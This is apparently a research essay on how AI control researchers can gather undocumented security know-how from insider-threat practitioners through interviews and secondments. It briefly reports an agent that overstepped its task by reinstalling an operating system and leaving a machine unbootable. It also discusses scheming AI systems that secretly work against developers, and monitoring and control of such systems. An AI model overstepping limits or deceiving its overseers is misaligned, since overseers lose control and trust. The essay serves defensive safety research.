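# Getting undocumented operational security knowledge into AI control research

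## AI control and its debt to security practice

AI control is the part of AI safety research that looks for safeguards meant to hold even if the AI system is working against them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that helped popularise the subject, explained how it differs from alignment research in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Alignment researchers try to prevent misalignment by training AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Control researchers assume that a system is already badly misaligned and ask how a company could still get useful work out of it without a disaster.

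Employers have long had a version of this problem. Shlegeris (2024), in *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, gives two examples. A bank must give tellers access to customers' accounts, which also lets them pay out false withdrawals. A software company must give engineers access to its code and data, and one of them might sabotage the code out of spite, look through users' private data for fun, or take the data to a competitor. Removing this access would remove the danger, but it would also prevent employees from doing their jobs.

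Security practitioners call someone in this position an insider, though they differ on whether the person must have done anything wrong. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, counts anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, which includes every employee. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reserve the word for a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and they point out that the definition also fits AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". CISA's broader definition suits AI control better, because safeguards have to be in place before anybody knows who will betray trust. An insider is therefore a person, or by extension an AI system, that has legitimate access and could misuse it.

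Insider risk is the security risk that comes from trusting someone or something with access, and it does not require malice. The US Department of Commerce includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) lists complacent and unintentional acts alongside malicious ones. AI control research concentrates on deliberate misuse, but accidents have been the more common finding at Google DeepMind. The company ran a monitor over about a million tasks by its coding agents (AI systems that program on their own), and most of the events it flagged came from agents misreading a request or pursuing a user's goal too eagerly, according to Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*. Most official American definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or to "personnel", as Apollo Research notes in *Misaligned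 AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), so a government programme built on them may not cover AI systems.

### Why control researchers turned to security

Shlegeris put the case to security specialists in February 2025. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the access that AI companies give their research staff. The companies vet people before letting them near the computing clusters, because an insider can sabotage research. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, one researcher apparently sabotaged colleagues' competing projects, then sat in the meetings where they tried to find the fault and adjusted the sabotage in response. An AI system that does the same research will need much the same access. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shlegeris imagined a company with perhaps 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest model, each running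 about 15 times as fast as a person.

He did not expect companies to keep a human watching every step, and his evidence was a small agent he had written for his own computer. The first version waited for him to press Enter before it ran each command. He later removed that step because a tool that needed his attention every five seconds was worthless to him. When he told the agent to find a way to log in to another machine, it logged in, kept going without being asked, and eventually reinstalled the operating system. The machine then failed to start. One programmer's anecdote cannot establish what a large company will do, but the pressure to remove inconvenient human checks is familiar.

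Security practitioners long ago gave up hope of admitting only trustworthy people, though a company might still hope to do this with AI systems that will have wide access and won't be watched at every step. Shlegeris retold, at second hand, a story about the former US defence secretary Robert Gates. After a mole was discovered, a senator asked Gates to guarantee that there were no more, and Gates replied that of course he could not. A large organisation cannot run on the assumption that it employs no spies, since a spy will deny being one, and Shlegeris sees the same difficulty with an AI system that behaves well for strategic reasons. He also wanted to borrow a way of thinking from cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer assumes that the adversary knows everything about the system except the secret key, and may not argue that the adversary probably won't think of a particular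 attack.

Drawing on security practice also had a practical attraction, because companies have to worry about human spies whatever happens with AI. In Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* (July 2025), Shlegeris and Julian Stastny compared such spies with "schemers", AI systems that secretly work against their developers. They judged the spy problem much better understood and its countermeasures far more thoroughly explored. They thought many of those countermeasures would also help against schemers, though not enough on their own. They also thought spies were more likely to appear first. Their rough figures, each with a question mark attached, were 80% that foreign governments will try to steal the technology and 25% for deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals.

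### The search for the closest field

Insider threat was one of several fields Shlegeris had drawn on, and he assessed each of them in the 2024 survey. Safety engineering, which is used to prevent failures in bridges and chemical plants, has the most methodical way of arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail, and AI safety researchers often take it as their model. Shlegeris thought this was a mistake, because accidents in that field mostly come from unexpected interactions between the parts of a complicated design, and usually no part is trying to cause one.

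He had a similar reservation about computer security in general. It typically fails when components that engineers understand well individually interact in ways nobody foresaw, whereas an AI deployment has far fewer components and people understand them far less. Adversarial risk analysis, which uses game theory to plan operations such as coast guard patrols, came closest to AI control in method, because its practitioners calculate the costs and risks of a strategy against an opponent who responds to it. But they usually know more about smugglers than anyone yet knows about the strategies of a misaligned AI system. Books on coups and wars gave him general ideas about power but very little technique.

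To learn about physical security, Shlegeris read the American rules on protecting nuclear power plants. The rules describe the attackers a plant must withstand, and he wanted to know whether that meant something like ten people or a thousand. He believed the answer was classified.

That left insider threat, especially where it involves access to computer systems, as the single field that "seems most closely analogous to AI control". An AI system has only the access its developer grants, and the developer faces the same tradeoff as a bank does with its employees, since more access makes the system both more useful and more dangerous. The consequences of getting caught are also similar. A blocked outside attacker can often return under a new account, but an insider loses access for good, so a dishonest employee and a scheming AI system both have strong reasons to stay hidden.

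Computer security also offered working methods. Shlegeris's favourite source was a Google book, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. One of its ideas is to give engineers a limited interface that covers their ordinary work instead of unrestricted access to live machines. Engineers who need more can override the limit, but overrides are rare enough that colleagues can examine each one closely. Shlegeris added that some teams "apparently" review all of them at a weekly meeting. His hedge is understandable, because a book can describe the interface, but outsiders can't easily learn whether the meeting happens or whether anyone speaks up at it.

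He also listed differences, and called one of them crucial. A randomly chosen second employee is a good check on the first because a company with very few spies is unlikely to pick another spy. Copies of one AI model may all be scheming, or none may be, so one copy is a poor check on another.

Shlegeris's main complaint about the field was that it seemed to lack a systematic way to decide whether a set of safeguards is good enough. Organisations mostly judge their schemes, he wrote, by "some combination of bespoke checklists, common sense, and a bit of red-teaming". Red-teaming means having authorised people attack an organisation to test its defences. Shlegeris is a well-read outsider and offered this only as an impression. Martin and Mercer, who write from the personnel security side, come close to agreeing. They say that many of that discipline's established processes and customs have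 "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". Organisations may have little evidence that their safeguards work, or some may have it and keep it private. Either would explain Shlegeris's impression, and nobody can tell which is true from the published literature alone.

### Security from outsiders and security from insiders

Shlegeris made the comparison more precise in a June 2025 post, listed in Redwood Research's *Reading List* as *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. The post describes two ends of a spectrum.

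One end is security from outsiders, such as Facebook users or Amazon cloud customers. There are very many of them and they need only a few kinds of access, so the company can restrict them with fixed, automated limits that don't require an employee to notice or react to anything. For example, nothing a user types into the box for a new Facebook post should ever open a stranger's private messages.

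The same companies rely on human judgement to guard against insiders, because their engineers need broad and detailed access, and no fixed rule can separate all the harmful uses of it from the legitimate ones. Several engineers must sign off on a sensitive command, and somebody reviews new code before it can touch users' data. This is practical because there are far fewer engineers than users, and an engineer who probes the defences risks dismissal or arrest and seldom gets many attempts. Companies also use human judgement against outsiders, as when security staff investigate odd signs of intrusion. They put some fixed limits on insiders too, through limited interfaces of the kind Google describes.

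When Shlegeris talked to security staff at AI companies about AI systems working as engineers and researchers inside the company, they often seemed to picture these systems as outsiders with access to only a small, locked-down set of tools. He guessed that this restriction would not last, because an AI system doing an employee's job would need an employee's access. Security staff would then face the difficult parts of both the insider and outsider problems, because the AI systems would have access as broad as an insider's and numbers more like those of outsiders. He was not sure he was right about the access, but said it was important to find out.

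Google DeepMind researchers have since agreed with him. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner, Simon and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents, like employees, need deep access to internal systems, so rigid boundaries alone are not feasible. Some commenters on Shlegeris's post were less convinced. One pointed out that human developers would also work faster with unrestricted control of the live database, yet most software companies don't give it to them. Another guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access. They disagree about how much useful work an AI system can do within narrow limits, and the answer may well change as the systems improve.

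### A reply from enterprise IT

The comment most relevant to where control researchers should look for help came from someone who described a background in enterprise IT and systems administration. The commenter agreed that the distinction between insiders and outsiders matters, and had seen security people take it seriously, but thought Shlegeris had missed some practical nuance. The commenter suggested that security staff who seem to treat an AI system as an outsider are probably thinking of a hard boundary between the machines that run the AI and the tools it may use. The commenter wrote that this kind of separation is already fairly common for people, since larger companies try not to let any one insider hold too much privileged access, and gave several examples.

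The commenter explained that a researcher might not know this because IT and information security mostly happen outside the academic literature, and companies do not like to talk about their specific precautions. Getting a rounded picture probably requires talking to many people with industry experience, because "nobody gets to see all that many implementations in full detail in one career".

This claim comes from one commenter, who offered no data and whose background readers have to take on trust. By the commenter's own argument, a single career also reveals little about what other companies do. The claim does fit the experience of Shlegeris, who had read widely but still found that one number was classified and had to qualify a claim with "apparently". It also fits Martin and Mercer's complaint that personnel security specialists and AI experts mostly do not think about each other's problem.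 Official guidance does little to connect the two groups. CISA revised its main guide to insider threats in September 2026, but the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive employees and omits the risk from AI systems themselves, as SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out.

Control researchers had already begun asking practitioners directly. In March 2025 Shlegeris publicly interviewed Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, about how national security organisations manage insiders. The interview was published as Kelly (2025), *Control & Computer Security*.

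*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), an October 2026 essay by Microsoft's chief executive, urges companies to treat AI models as insider risks and to apply what they have learned over decades about establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and containing damage. Those principles have been public for years. Knowing how to keep them working day to day, with real staff and deadlines, is operational security knowledge. If the commenter is right, much of this knowledge is undocumented, meaning that outside researchers have no way to read it. Researchers who want to use it in AI control have to work out how to obtain it from the people and organisations that hold it, how to check that a practice exists as described and reduces harm, and whether a practice that works on people also works on AI systems.

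## Four reasons security knowledge goes undocumented

Outside researchers may be unable to read about a security practice because practitioners cannot fully put it into words, a government has classified it, a company keeps it confidential, or nobody has written it down. Each obstacle needs a different remedy. For example, a company's management can agree to lift its own confidentiality, but that does not help experts describe judgement they cannot fully explain.

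| Kind | Why outsiders cannot read it | Who could release it | What would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit | Its holders use it but cannot fully put it into words | Practitioners, and only by passing it on in person | Researchers watch them or work beside them |
| Classified | A government has decided that disclosure would damage national security | The agency that classified it | The agency declassifies it or clears a researcher to see it |
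| Confidential | A contract, a legal risk or a commercial interest keeps people quiet | The organisation, and sometimes its clients too | They consent, perhaps on condition of anonymity |
| Merely unwritten | Nobody had the time or a reason to write it down | Anyone who knows it | Somebody asks, and the person has time to answer |

### Tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* traces it to Polanyi's belief that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia had attacked the freedom of science. In response, he argued that much of what scientists know is too personal for any state to possess. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it.

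The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968. The design stayed classified until the laboratory announced it in 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

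Collins later explained one cause of failure in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the laser's top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The experts didn't fully understand their own machines either, and sometimes they passed on requirements that didn't matter. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another group found impossible. But a British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly into shape by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

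Collins's later paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), defined tacit knowledge more broadly, as anything scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in words and diagrams. This includes tricks people deliberately conceal and details they never thought to mention. The definition suits a study of why experiments are hard to repeat, but it is too broad for someone deciding how to obtain security knowledge, because an engineer could write down a concealed trick. It is more useful to keep "tacit" for know-how that its holder could not write down even with permission and time.

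### Studying nuclear weapons designers from outside

No study of tacit knowledge in security work is as thorough as one about nuclear weapons. In 1995, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could ever "uninvent" the bomb, which is usually thought impossible because so much of the physics is public. They argued that design also depends on skills that people learn from each other and by testing. If nobody designed or built a weapon for perhaps two generations, those skills might die out. People could still build weapons again, but they would have to reinvent part of the work, even with the old documents. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a version of the study.

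Some of the evidence is historical. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project took. Its leader asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. It first planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

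MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. The two researchers had no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters. They asked how designers work, not about the features of particular weapons. Designers told them that even the best computer models are approximations, and that they relied on judgement developed through testing and working with experienced colleagues. For example, it takes judgement to decide whether two weapons made to the same design are similar enough to treat as identical.

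These interviewees had a motive to stress judgement. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and designers who opposed it could argue that computer models would never replace testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked for people with different interests. The minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A researcher asking security staff whether their own skills are indispensable would need a similar check.

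The historical evidence is weaker. Nearly every country had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so the length of a programme is poor evidence of how hard the design was. Foreign programmes also seem to have succeeded at their first tests, in some cases without help from anyone who had designed a bomb before. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but probably doesn't stop it. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, had to design one from unclassified sources. Their design suggests that outsiders can get started, but it was only on paper, so they didn't face the manufacturing problems that occupied the Soviet and British teams.

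Tacit skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands" and now runs on a machine that laboratories buy. Some of what security analysts do by feel may also be built into tools. But buying equipment does not always supply the skill. Iraq bought a lot of specialised machinery and still had no nuclear bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its best source of material for one.

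I think the study's method transfers to control research better than its conclusion does. An outsider can get useful answers by asking experts how they reach a decision, without asking for the secrets involved. A control researcher could ask security staff what makes them escalate a case without asking which systems they watch. However, an outsider cannot compare the answers with the records.

The study also covers the period of about three years from 1958 when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. Former staff recalled that colleagues came to trust their computer programs more as senior people left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Security teams that rarely catch a real insider may also grow confident in untested procedures.

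### Classified knowledge and prepublication review

American agencies classify information by the harm its disclosure could cause. *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, a federal appeals court opinion (Niemeyer, 2021), sets out the levels: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. Information about intelligence activities or infrastructure vulnerabilities can be classified, and much of what governments know about catching insiders could plausibly fall into either category.

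Retired officials cannot release this knowledge on their own judgement. Before they see classified material, they sign an agreement never to disclose it without authorisation. CIA employees also agree to let the agency review what they write about intelligence, including fiction, and this obligation has no end date. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* describes a lifetime obligation that extends to contractors and interns.

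American intelligence agencies use prepublication review to check what former employees want to disclose. Intelligence Community Directive 711, issued in July 2024, set common rules for these reviews. Former employees send their material to the last agency they worked for, which may pass it to other agencies with an interest in it. The former employer replies with one list of what the author may disclose, must change or must leave out. It aims to finish within 30 business days, or 90 days for a book, and the author then has 60 business days to appeal a refusal.

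Interviews, speeches and even résumés can need review, as can material meant for a single person without clearance, such as a co-author. A retired official may therefore need approval before discussing a case privately with a control researcher. Material needs review if a "fully-informed person" might reasonably think it contains or derives from classified intelligence. Some people took this to cover everything, since nobody can know what a fully informed person would think. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025) says they need not submit material that could not reasonably be thought classified, but encourages them to submit material when in doubt.

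Five former employees of national security agencies challenged an earlier version of the system in *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules did not make clear what people had to submit and gave officials sweeping discretion to suppress speech. In June 2021 the appeals court held that the rules were a reasonable way to protect sensitive information. The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2022) relied on *Snepp v. United States*, a 1980 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a CIA employee's secrecy agreement. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Edgar* in May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*.

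One of the five, Richard Immerman, had worked in the intelligence director's office for less than two years. He waited nearly six months for an answer about his history of the CIA. The agency then demanded extensive cuts, all to publicly sourced material, some of which the CIA had itself published. This account comes from *Edgar v. Haines*, by the ACLU, which represented him. The courts dismissed the case before any trial of the facts.

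Reform of prepublication review has been slow. A congressional committee asked for a fairer and faster process in 2016, and the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that the committee was still waiting. The 2024 directive improved the process, but Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* criticises it for setting targets without firm deadlines. An agency can block a publication by taking too long to review it. A retired official who is doing a researcher a favour may stick to generalities to avoid even a few months' wait.

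### Confidential and merely unwritten knowledge

Companies use non-disclosure agreements to stop employees, consultants and suppliers from talking, but people also withhold information without any contract. In the laser study, Collins found university physicists who thought of each other as competitors. They seldom refused a visit, but one laboratory showed a visitor only part of its apparatus, and other scientists answered questions without volunteering anything. One described his approach as "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article should prove that its authors had done the work without enabling anyone else to do it.

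A business has stronger reasons for silence than those physicists did. When MacKenzie studied the laser gyroscope, a navigation instrument, commercial confidentiality kept his interviewees from discussing its economics in the detail he wanted. Security staff also have to consider their clients, and lawyers influence what a company records after an incident. A company's management can release the company's own knowledge, but a consultant needs a client's permission to share a practice seen at that client's office. Disclosure may also burden a company while mostly benefiting others, so the company may keep even harmless details private.

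Plenty of other knowledge stays inside an organisation even though nobody is keeping it secret. Collins describes a Russian team that measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. For about 20 years, nobody in the West could match its results. A member of the team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then visited a laboratory in Glasgow. The physicists there learned that they could halve the time they spent pumping air out of the apparatus before a trial run, and that they should hang the crystal from a much shorter thread. Checkhov could have written either point in a sentence, but published reports tend to leave out such details. One Russian publication did include a drawing of a crystal on a short thread, but readers could easily have taken it for a rough sketch.

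A security team's equivalent might be the reason for an old exception in an access rule. Everyone on the team knows the reason and could explain it in a minute, but nobody has written it down. An outsider can't ask about the exception without knowing that it exists, and the team may not realise that it needs explaining.

### When several obstacles apply

Suppose an analyst in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, sees an alert on a classified network and feels sure it is harmless. That feeling is tacit, and it depends on the network's normal behaviour, which is classified. Declassifying the alerts would give outsiders records they could not interpret. An interviewer without a clearance would get a description that lacked the most informative details.

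A researcher would therefore need a clearance, then time working beside the analyst, and then a review of anything written for publication. Some of what looks like intuition might be facts that nobody has written down, such as that a particular server sends a burst of data every Monday. The four kinds are obstacles, and several can apply to the same piece of knowledge. Canada removed one obstacle when it declassified the laser, but the British laboratories still had to learn the undocumented parts in person.

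Access to secrets does not guarantee skill either. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had, according to Dennis, all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge, but their first two tests failed. The comparison is imperfect because they had chosen an unfamiliar design.

It may be easier to look for the same skill in less secret work. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that people can learn some of what weapons designers know by working in civilian nuclear power. An analyst at a bank may likewise develop a feel for harmless alerts that resembles that of an analyst on a classified network. Someone who has seen both networks would have to judge how close the resemblance is.

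### Does publication help attackers?

Organisations often justify secrecy by saying that publication would help attackers. The argument needs four premises:

1. Attackers do not already know the practice.
2. They would learn it from the publication.
3. Knowing it would make their attacks more likely to succeed.
4. The added harm would outweigh the benefit to defenders who read the same publication.

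Attackers can read what defenders publish. Insiders already know many of the rules they work under, so publishing those rules tells them little, but they are less likely to know how investigators choose whom to look at. Publication is a particular concern for AI control because developers train their models on large amounts of public text, so a published account of a safeguard could end up in the training data of the system it is meant to restrain.

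Written security knowledge may help attackers, even though the laser and bomb cases suggest that it is of limited use without the skill to apply it. An attacker may need only one fact, such as which records nobody reads, whereas a defender needs the whole skill. Whether knowledge helps an attacker depends on its detail. A rule that two people must approve a payment still works when everyone knows about it, but a schedule of security checks may not. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle try to rely on as few secrets as possible, but practices that depend on human attention tend to rely on secrets like that schedule.

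The balance of harm and benefit is the hardest premise to defend, because secrecy also hides bad practice. A useless safeguard can survive for years if outsiders cannot examine it, and the people who decide what stays secret may be the ones whom disclosure would embarrass. Just Security reports that agencies have held up publications to avoid embarrassment. It also reports that a career official spent hundreds of hours reviewing a book by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. White House officials told her not to issue a decision, and a political appointee with no experience of such work then reviewed the manuscript again. The Free Speech Center notes that Mark Fallon, a plaintiff in *Edgar v. Haines*, alleged that redactions in his book protected the CIA from embarrassment rather than protecting national security.

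These cases show that officials can abuse secrecy, but not how often it conceals poor security. Trying to suppress information can also help reveal it. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt ultimately failed, and MacKenzie and Spinardi note that it drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses.

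On balance, the argument justifies withholding settings, schedules and known gaps. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the general form of a practice or evidence about whether the practice works, which are mostly what control researchers need.

### Sharing knowledge without publishing it

Researchers can sometimes use knowledge that they cannot publish. With a security clearance, they can read classified material and help design safeguards for people who also hold clearances. But they then accept the same lifetime review as retired officials, and one of the Just Security article's authors turned down government posts because of it. As part of the British government, the UK AI Security Institute can have staff with clearances, which is harder for a small independent research group to arrange.

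Secondments, in which someone works for another organisation for a time, suit tacit knowledge best because they allow the long personal contact that the laser builders needed. They also build trust, sometimes before the evidence justifies it. The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian results after a few days in Moscow, long before they had seen a successful measurement. They kept believing them when their own attempts failed, and even when Checkhov told them that the crystal he had left behind was worse than he had said. They were proved right in June 1999, but a researcher who spends a month with an impressive security team might come away just as convinced and be wrong.

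Closed meetings often use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended. The rule helps people who fear embarrassment or trouble with an employer, but it does not release anyone from a contract or from prepublication review. Shlegeris informally did something similar when he described his conversations with security staff at AI companies without naming the companies. Readers learned his impression but could not judge how many companies it covered.

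For written material, security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share something. Red is for the individual recipients only, amber for people in their organisation (and sometimes its clients) who need to know, green for the wider community and clear for everyone. The labels rely on trust, so companies with more to lose may want a contract as well.

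In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Control researchers at member companies may benefit, but those outside still have to ask practitioners themselves.

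## Interviewing and observing practitioners

Experts who explain how they do their job tend to leave out a large part of it, even when they are trying to help. Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, measured how much surgeons leave out when they teach. They filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a reference list of 46 steps that three other surgeons had helped to build.

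On average, the experts omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge on the list, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. For someone trying to learn about security, the missing decisions are the most worrying, because anyone can look up how to disable an account, but knowing when to do it takes experience.

The researchers also interviewed the same three experts. Without prompting, the experts recalled 44% of the steps, hardly more than the roughly 40% they had covered in their lessons. Structured prompts raised their recall to only 66%.

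These results come from three people in one branch of medicine. The list contained only five decisions, so a single forgotten decision moved an expert's score by 20 percentage points. The prompts always came after the unprompted recall, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. The operation also has a fairly fixed sequence, which many security investigations lack. Security staff may well score differently, but there is little reason to expect them to do much better, because they also forget things and have reasons to keep quiet that the surgeons did not.

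The prompts came from cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for recovering the cues and decisions that experts leave out when they describe their work. In one example of what these methods can find, from *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005), a weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many storeys she could see of the buildings towards the city centre. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. The rule was valuable to her, but no organisation would put it in a formal procedure. Hoffman thinks everyone who works in a complicated setting has knowledge like this, and that much of it departs from what they are supposed to do. Security staff may be reluctant to tell a stranger about the ways they depart from procedure.

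### Asking about a single incident

The critical decision method is a form of cognitive task analysis in which an interviewer takes an expert through one real incident several times, asking for something different on each pass. The standard paper on it is *Use of the critical decision method to elicit expert knowledge* (Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt, 1998). Learning to use the method well has usually required a long apprenticeship. Militello led the development of a simpler set of methods, published in 1998, for people with no background in cognitive psychology, and describes that work in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026). Hoffman's protocols also include a shortened version for researchers who are new to a field. Control researchers could start with either the simpler methods or the shortened version.

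Suppose a control researcher wants to know how companies revoke a suspected employee's access. The researcher asks the head of security at a software company, who answers that the company has a policy and disables accounts promptly. This may be true, but it doesn't help much. In the following invented interview, the researcher takes the same person through the four stages of the method.

The researcher first asks the practitioner about the last time she cut off someone's access while still unsure whether that person had done anything wrong. It should be a case in which she made the decisions herself and found them hard, because questions about routine cases get routine answers. She chooses the case of an engineer who had resigned and was copying files. Her first account takes thirty seconds. Human resources (HR) told her about the resignation on Tuesday, her team noticed the copying the same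 day, and they disabled his account on Thursday.

The two of them then write out a timeline, and the researcher asks her to correct it. When the researcher points out that Wednesday is blank, she remembers that the engineer was the only person who could release updates to customers. She spent the day finding someone else who could, without telling that person why. She left this out because she didn't think of it as part of revoking access.

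On the third pass through the timeline, the researcher asks the practitioner what she noticed at each entry, which other options she considered and whether she looked at any guidance. The copying had not alarmed her much, since departing engineers often take samples of their work, but some of the files belonged to a project this engineer had never worked on. She had thought about cutting off his access on Tuesday, but she did not yet know what other accounts he had set up and didn't want to warn him while he could still use them. The researcher also learns that company policy required her to disable his account on the day she became suspicious, and that she thinks she was right to break it.

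Finally, the researcher asks what-if questions that change one fact at a time. The interviewee says that if the engineer had been able to read customers' data, she would have cut him off within the hour and accepted a delayed release. If he had not resigned, she would have wanted a second opinion before doing anything. The researcher also asks what someone new to the interviewee's job would have got wrong, and she says a newcomer would have disabled his main account and stopped there.

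She had answered the general question with a sentence about promptness, but when she went through the incident, she gave a reason to delay and a point at which she would stop delaying. She also checks what depends on a person, and what other access that person has created, before she acts. A control researcher could ask other security teams about these points, or ask what the equivalents would be for an AI system that a company has begun to distrust.

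This is still only her version of events. People tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were, and she knows how the story ended. The researcher could ask when HR sent its message and when the account closed, interview the HR manager separately, or check her version against the written policy. Hoffman suggests that researchers who want to verify their findings against an organisation's procedures may want to put off reading them. He recommends reading other documents beforehand, to avoid wasting an expert's time on basic questions, such as asking "What is limestone?" in his study of people who interpret aerial photographs.

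Some interviewees will say they can't think of a suitable incident. Hoffman lists questions to jog their memories, including one about times when the expert's judgement conflicted with the data or the equipment. Others will have an incident in mind but won't be allowed to discuss it. Militello's set of methods includes an interview about a simulated incident, which avoids this problem.

In *Toss If Perishable*, Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) gave 25 students invented security incidents to investigate. The students received a short briefing and had to ask for any further data. In the first exercise, they also had to explain each request to a researcher, so the researcher could follow their reasoning. Students can't supply an expert's knowledge, but experienced analysts could do the same exercise without revealing anything about their employers' networks.

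### What Kelly could and could not say

Shlegeris's conversation with Kelly, the retired FBI agent, was a conference session that neither of them presented as research. It is still a useful example of a control researcher questioning a practitioner, because the full transcript is public and readers can see which questions worked.

Kelly said early on that he would keep to public information because the session was being recorded and the room was not secure. Much of what he then described was official structure: vetting before hiring, access limited to what a job requires, and teams that look for insiders who got through the vetting. He also said that American agencies once ran these teams to differing standards, and that some smaller agencies mainly used secret information that others had collected. By his account, the government began a reform after Chelsea Manning gave classified files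 to WikiLeaks, and was still carrying it out when Edward Snowden took far more sensitive material from the National Security Agency.

Shlegeris most wanted to know how the national security agencies divide their effort between vetting people and monitoring them afterwards, because AI companies face a similar choice between alignment and control. Kelly first explained which department handles each. When Shlegeris pressed him on cost, he said the security programme as a whole was probably "many times the magnitude" of the insider threat programme, which he described as a small specialist team. Background investigators sometimes go back to a recruit's eighteenth birthday and knock on neighbours' doors. Shlegeris then summarised the two efforts as "similar-ish", with neither clearly bigger. Kelly said "Yeah", but a moment later said he did not know.

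These answers could support very different conclusions if quoted separately. Even the first doesn't settle the question, because a security programme pays for locks and computer security as well as vetting. It seems that Kelly didn't know, and perhaps nobody has added up the figures. He also said he didn't think anybody knew whether the United States is better or worse than other countries at stopping insiders, since there is no agreed measure. The exchange also shows why interviewers should avoid offering a summary for the interviewee to accept. A better question might have been how many people did each job in one office that Kelly knew well, if he was free to say.

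At another point, Shlegeris suggested that malicious activity must be hard to spot if employees are constantly pushing against security rules to get their work done. Kelly, who had just said that most minor violations come from people trying to do their jobs, replied that people "are not supposed to be pushing against the controls", and the audience laughed. His reply described what the rules require, although Shlegeris had asked about what people do. Asking Kelly about the last such violation he had dealt with, and how he decided it was innocent, might have led to a more informative answer.

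He was more informative about his own experience. He couldn't take his phone into the office, and he went there every day during the pandemic because he couldn't do secret work at home. He once fell for a fake scam email that his employer had sent to test its staff, and he had never heard of anyone losing a job for that. Shlegeris had learned while they prepared for the session that covert tests of employees raise legal problems he hadn't thought of, so some of the most useful elicitation took place in private, before the recording began.

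### Interviews with larger groups

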